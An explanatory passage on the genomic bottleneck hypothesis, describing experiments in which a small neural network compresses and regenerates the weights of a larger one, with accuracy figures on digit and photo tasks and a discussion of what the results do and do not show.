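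By the accounting rule for memory, experience can add as many bits to a brain as the senses take in, so the genome does not limit the complexity of an adult brain. Its 6 billion bits limit only what the genome can build in, and the amount it actually builds in must be lower, since many genes have nothing to do with behaviour.

Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a small "genome" can specify a larger network that works without training. The genome is itself a neural network. It takes the binary labels assigned to two neurons in the larger network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The researchers alternated between training the large network on its task and training the small one to reproduce the large one's weights. They then tested the weights that the small network generated, with no further training.

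| Task | Compression of the weights | Correct without further training | Correct after ordinary full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 322-fold | 94% | about 98% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,038-fold | 79% | about 98% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy in both tasks. When the experimenters shuffled the generated weights for the digit task, accuracy fell to 10%, so the original accuracy depended on how the weights were arranged.

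The compressed networks started ahead but didn't learn faster. Weights from the digit task slightly slowed learning on a new task, recognising clothes. But in a test with photographs, passing on the first two layers through the small network helped more with reading house numbers than copying those layers directly. So compression sometimes kept what was general and discarded what was specific to the old task, as Zador's argument would suggest, but not reliably.

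In a later version of the method, described in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), the genome encodes a probability distribution for each connection instead of a fixed strength. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) applies the method to recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back into itself, and finds solutions that perform equally well with much more compressible weights.

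The ratios in these experiments count parameters, not bits, and are far below the factor of 17,000 or more between the brain's connections and the genome. The experiments show that a short description can produce a working network for simple tasks. In the digit task, the longer of the two descriptions gave the best accuracy. The experiments don't show how short a description could be, because a better compression method might reach the same accuracy with fewer parameters.
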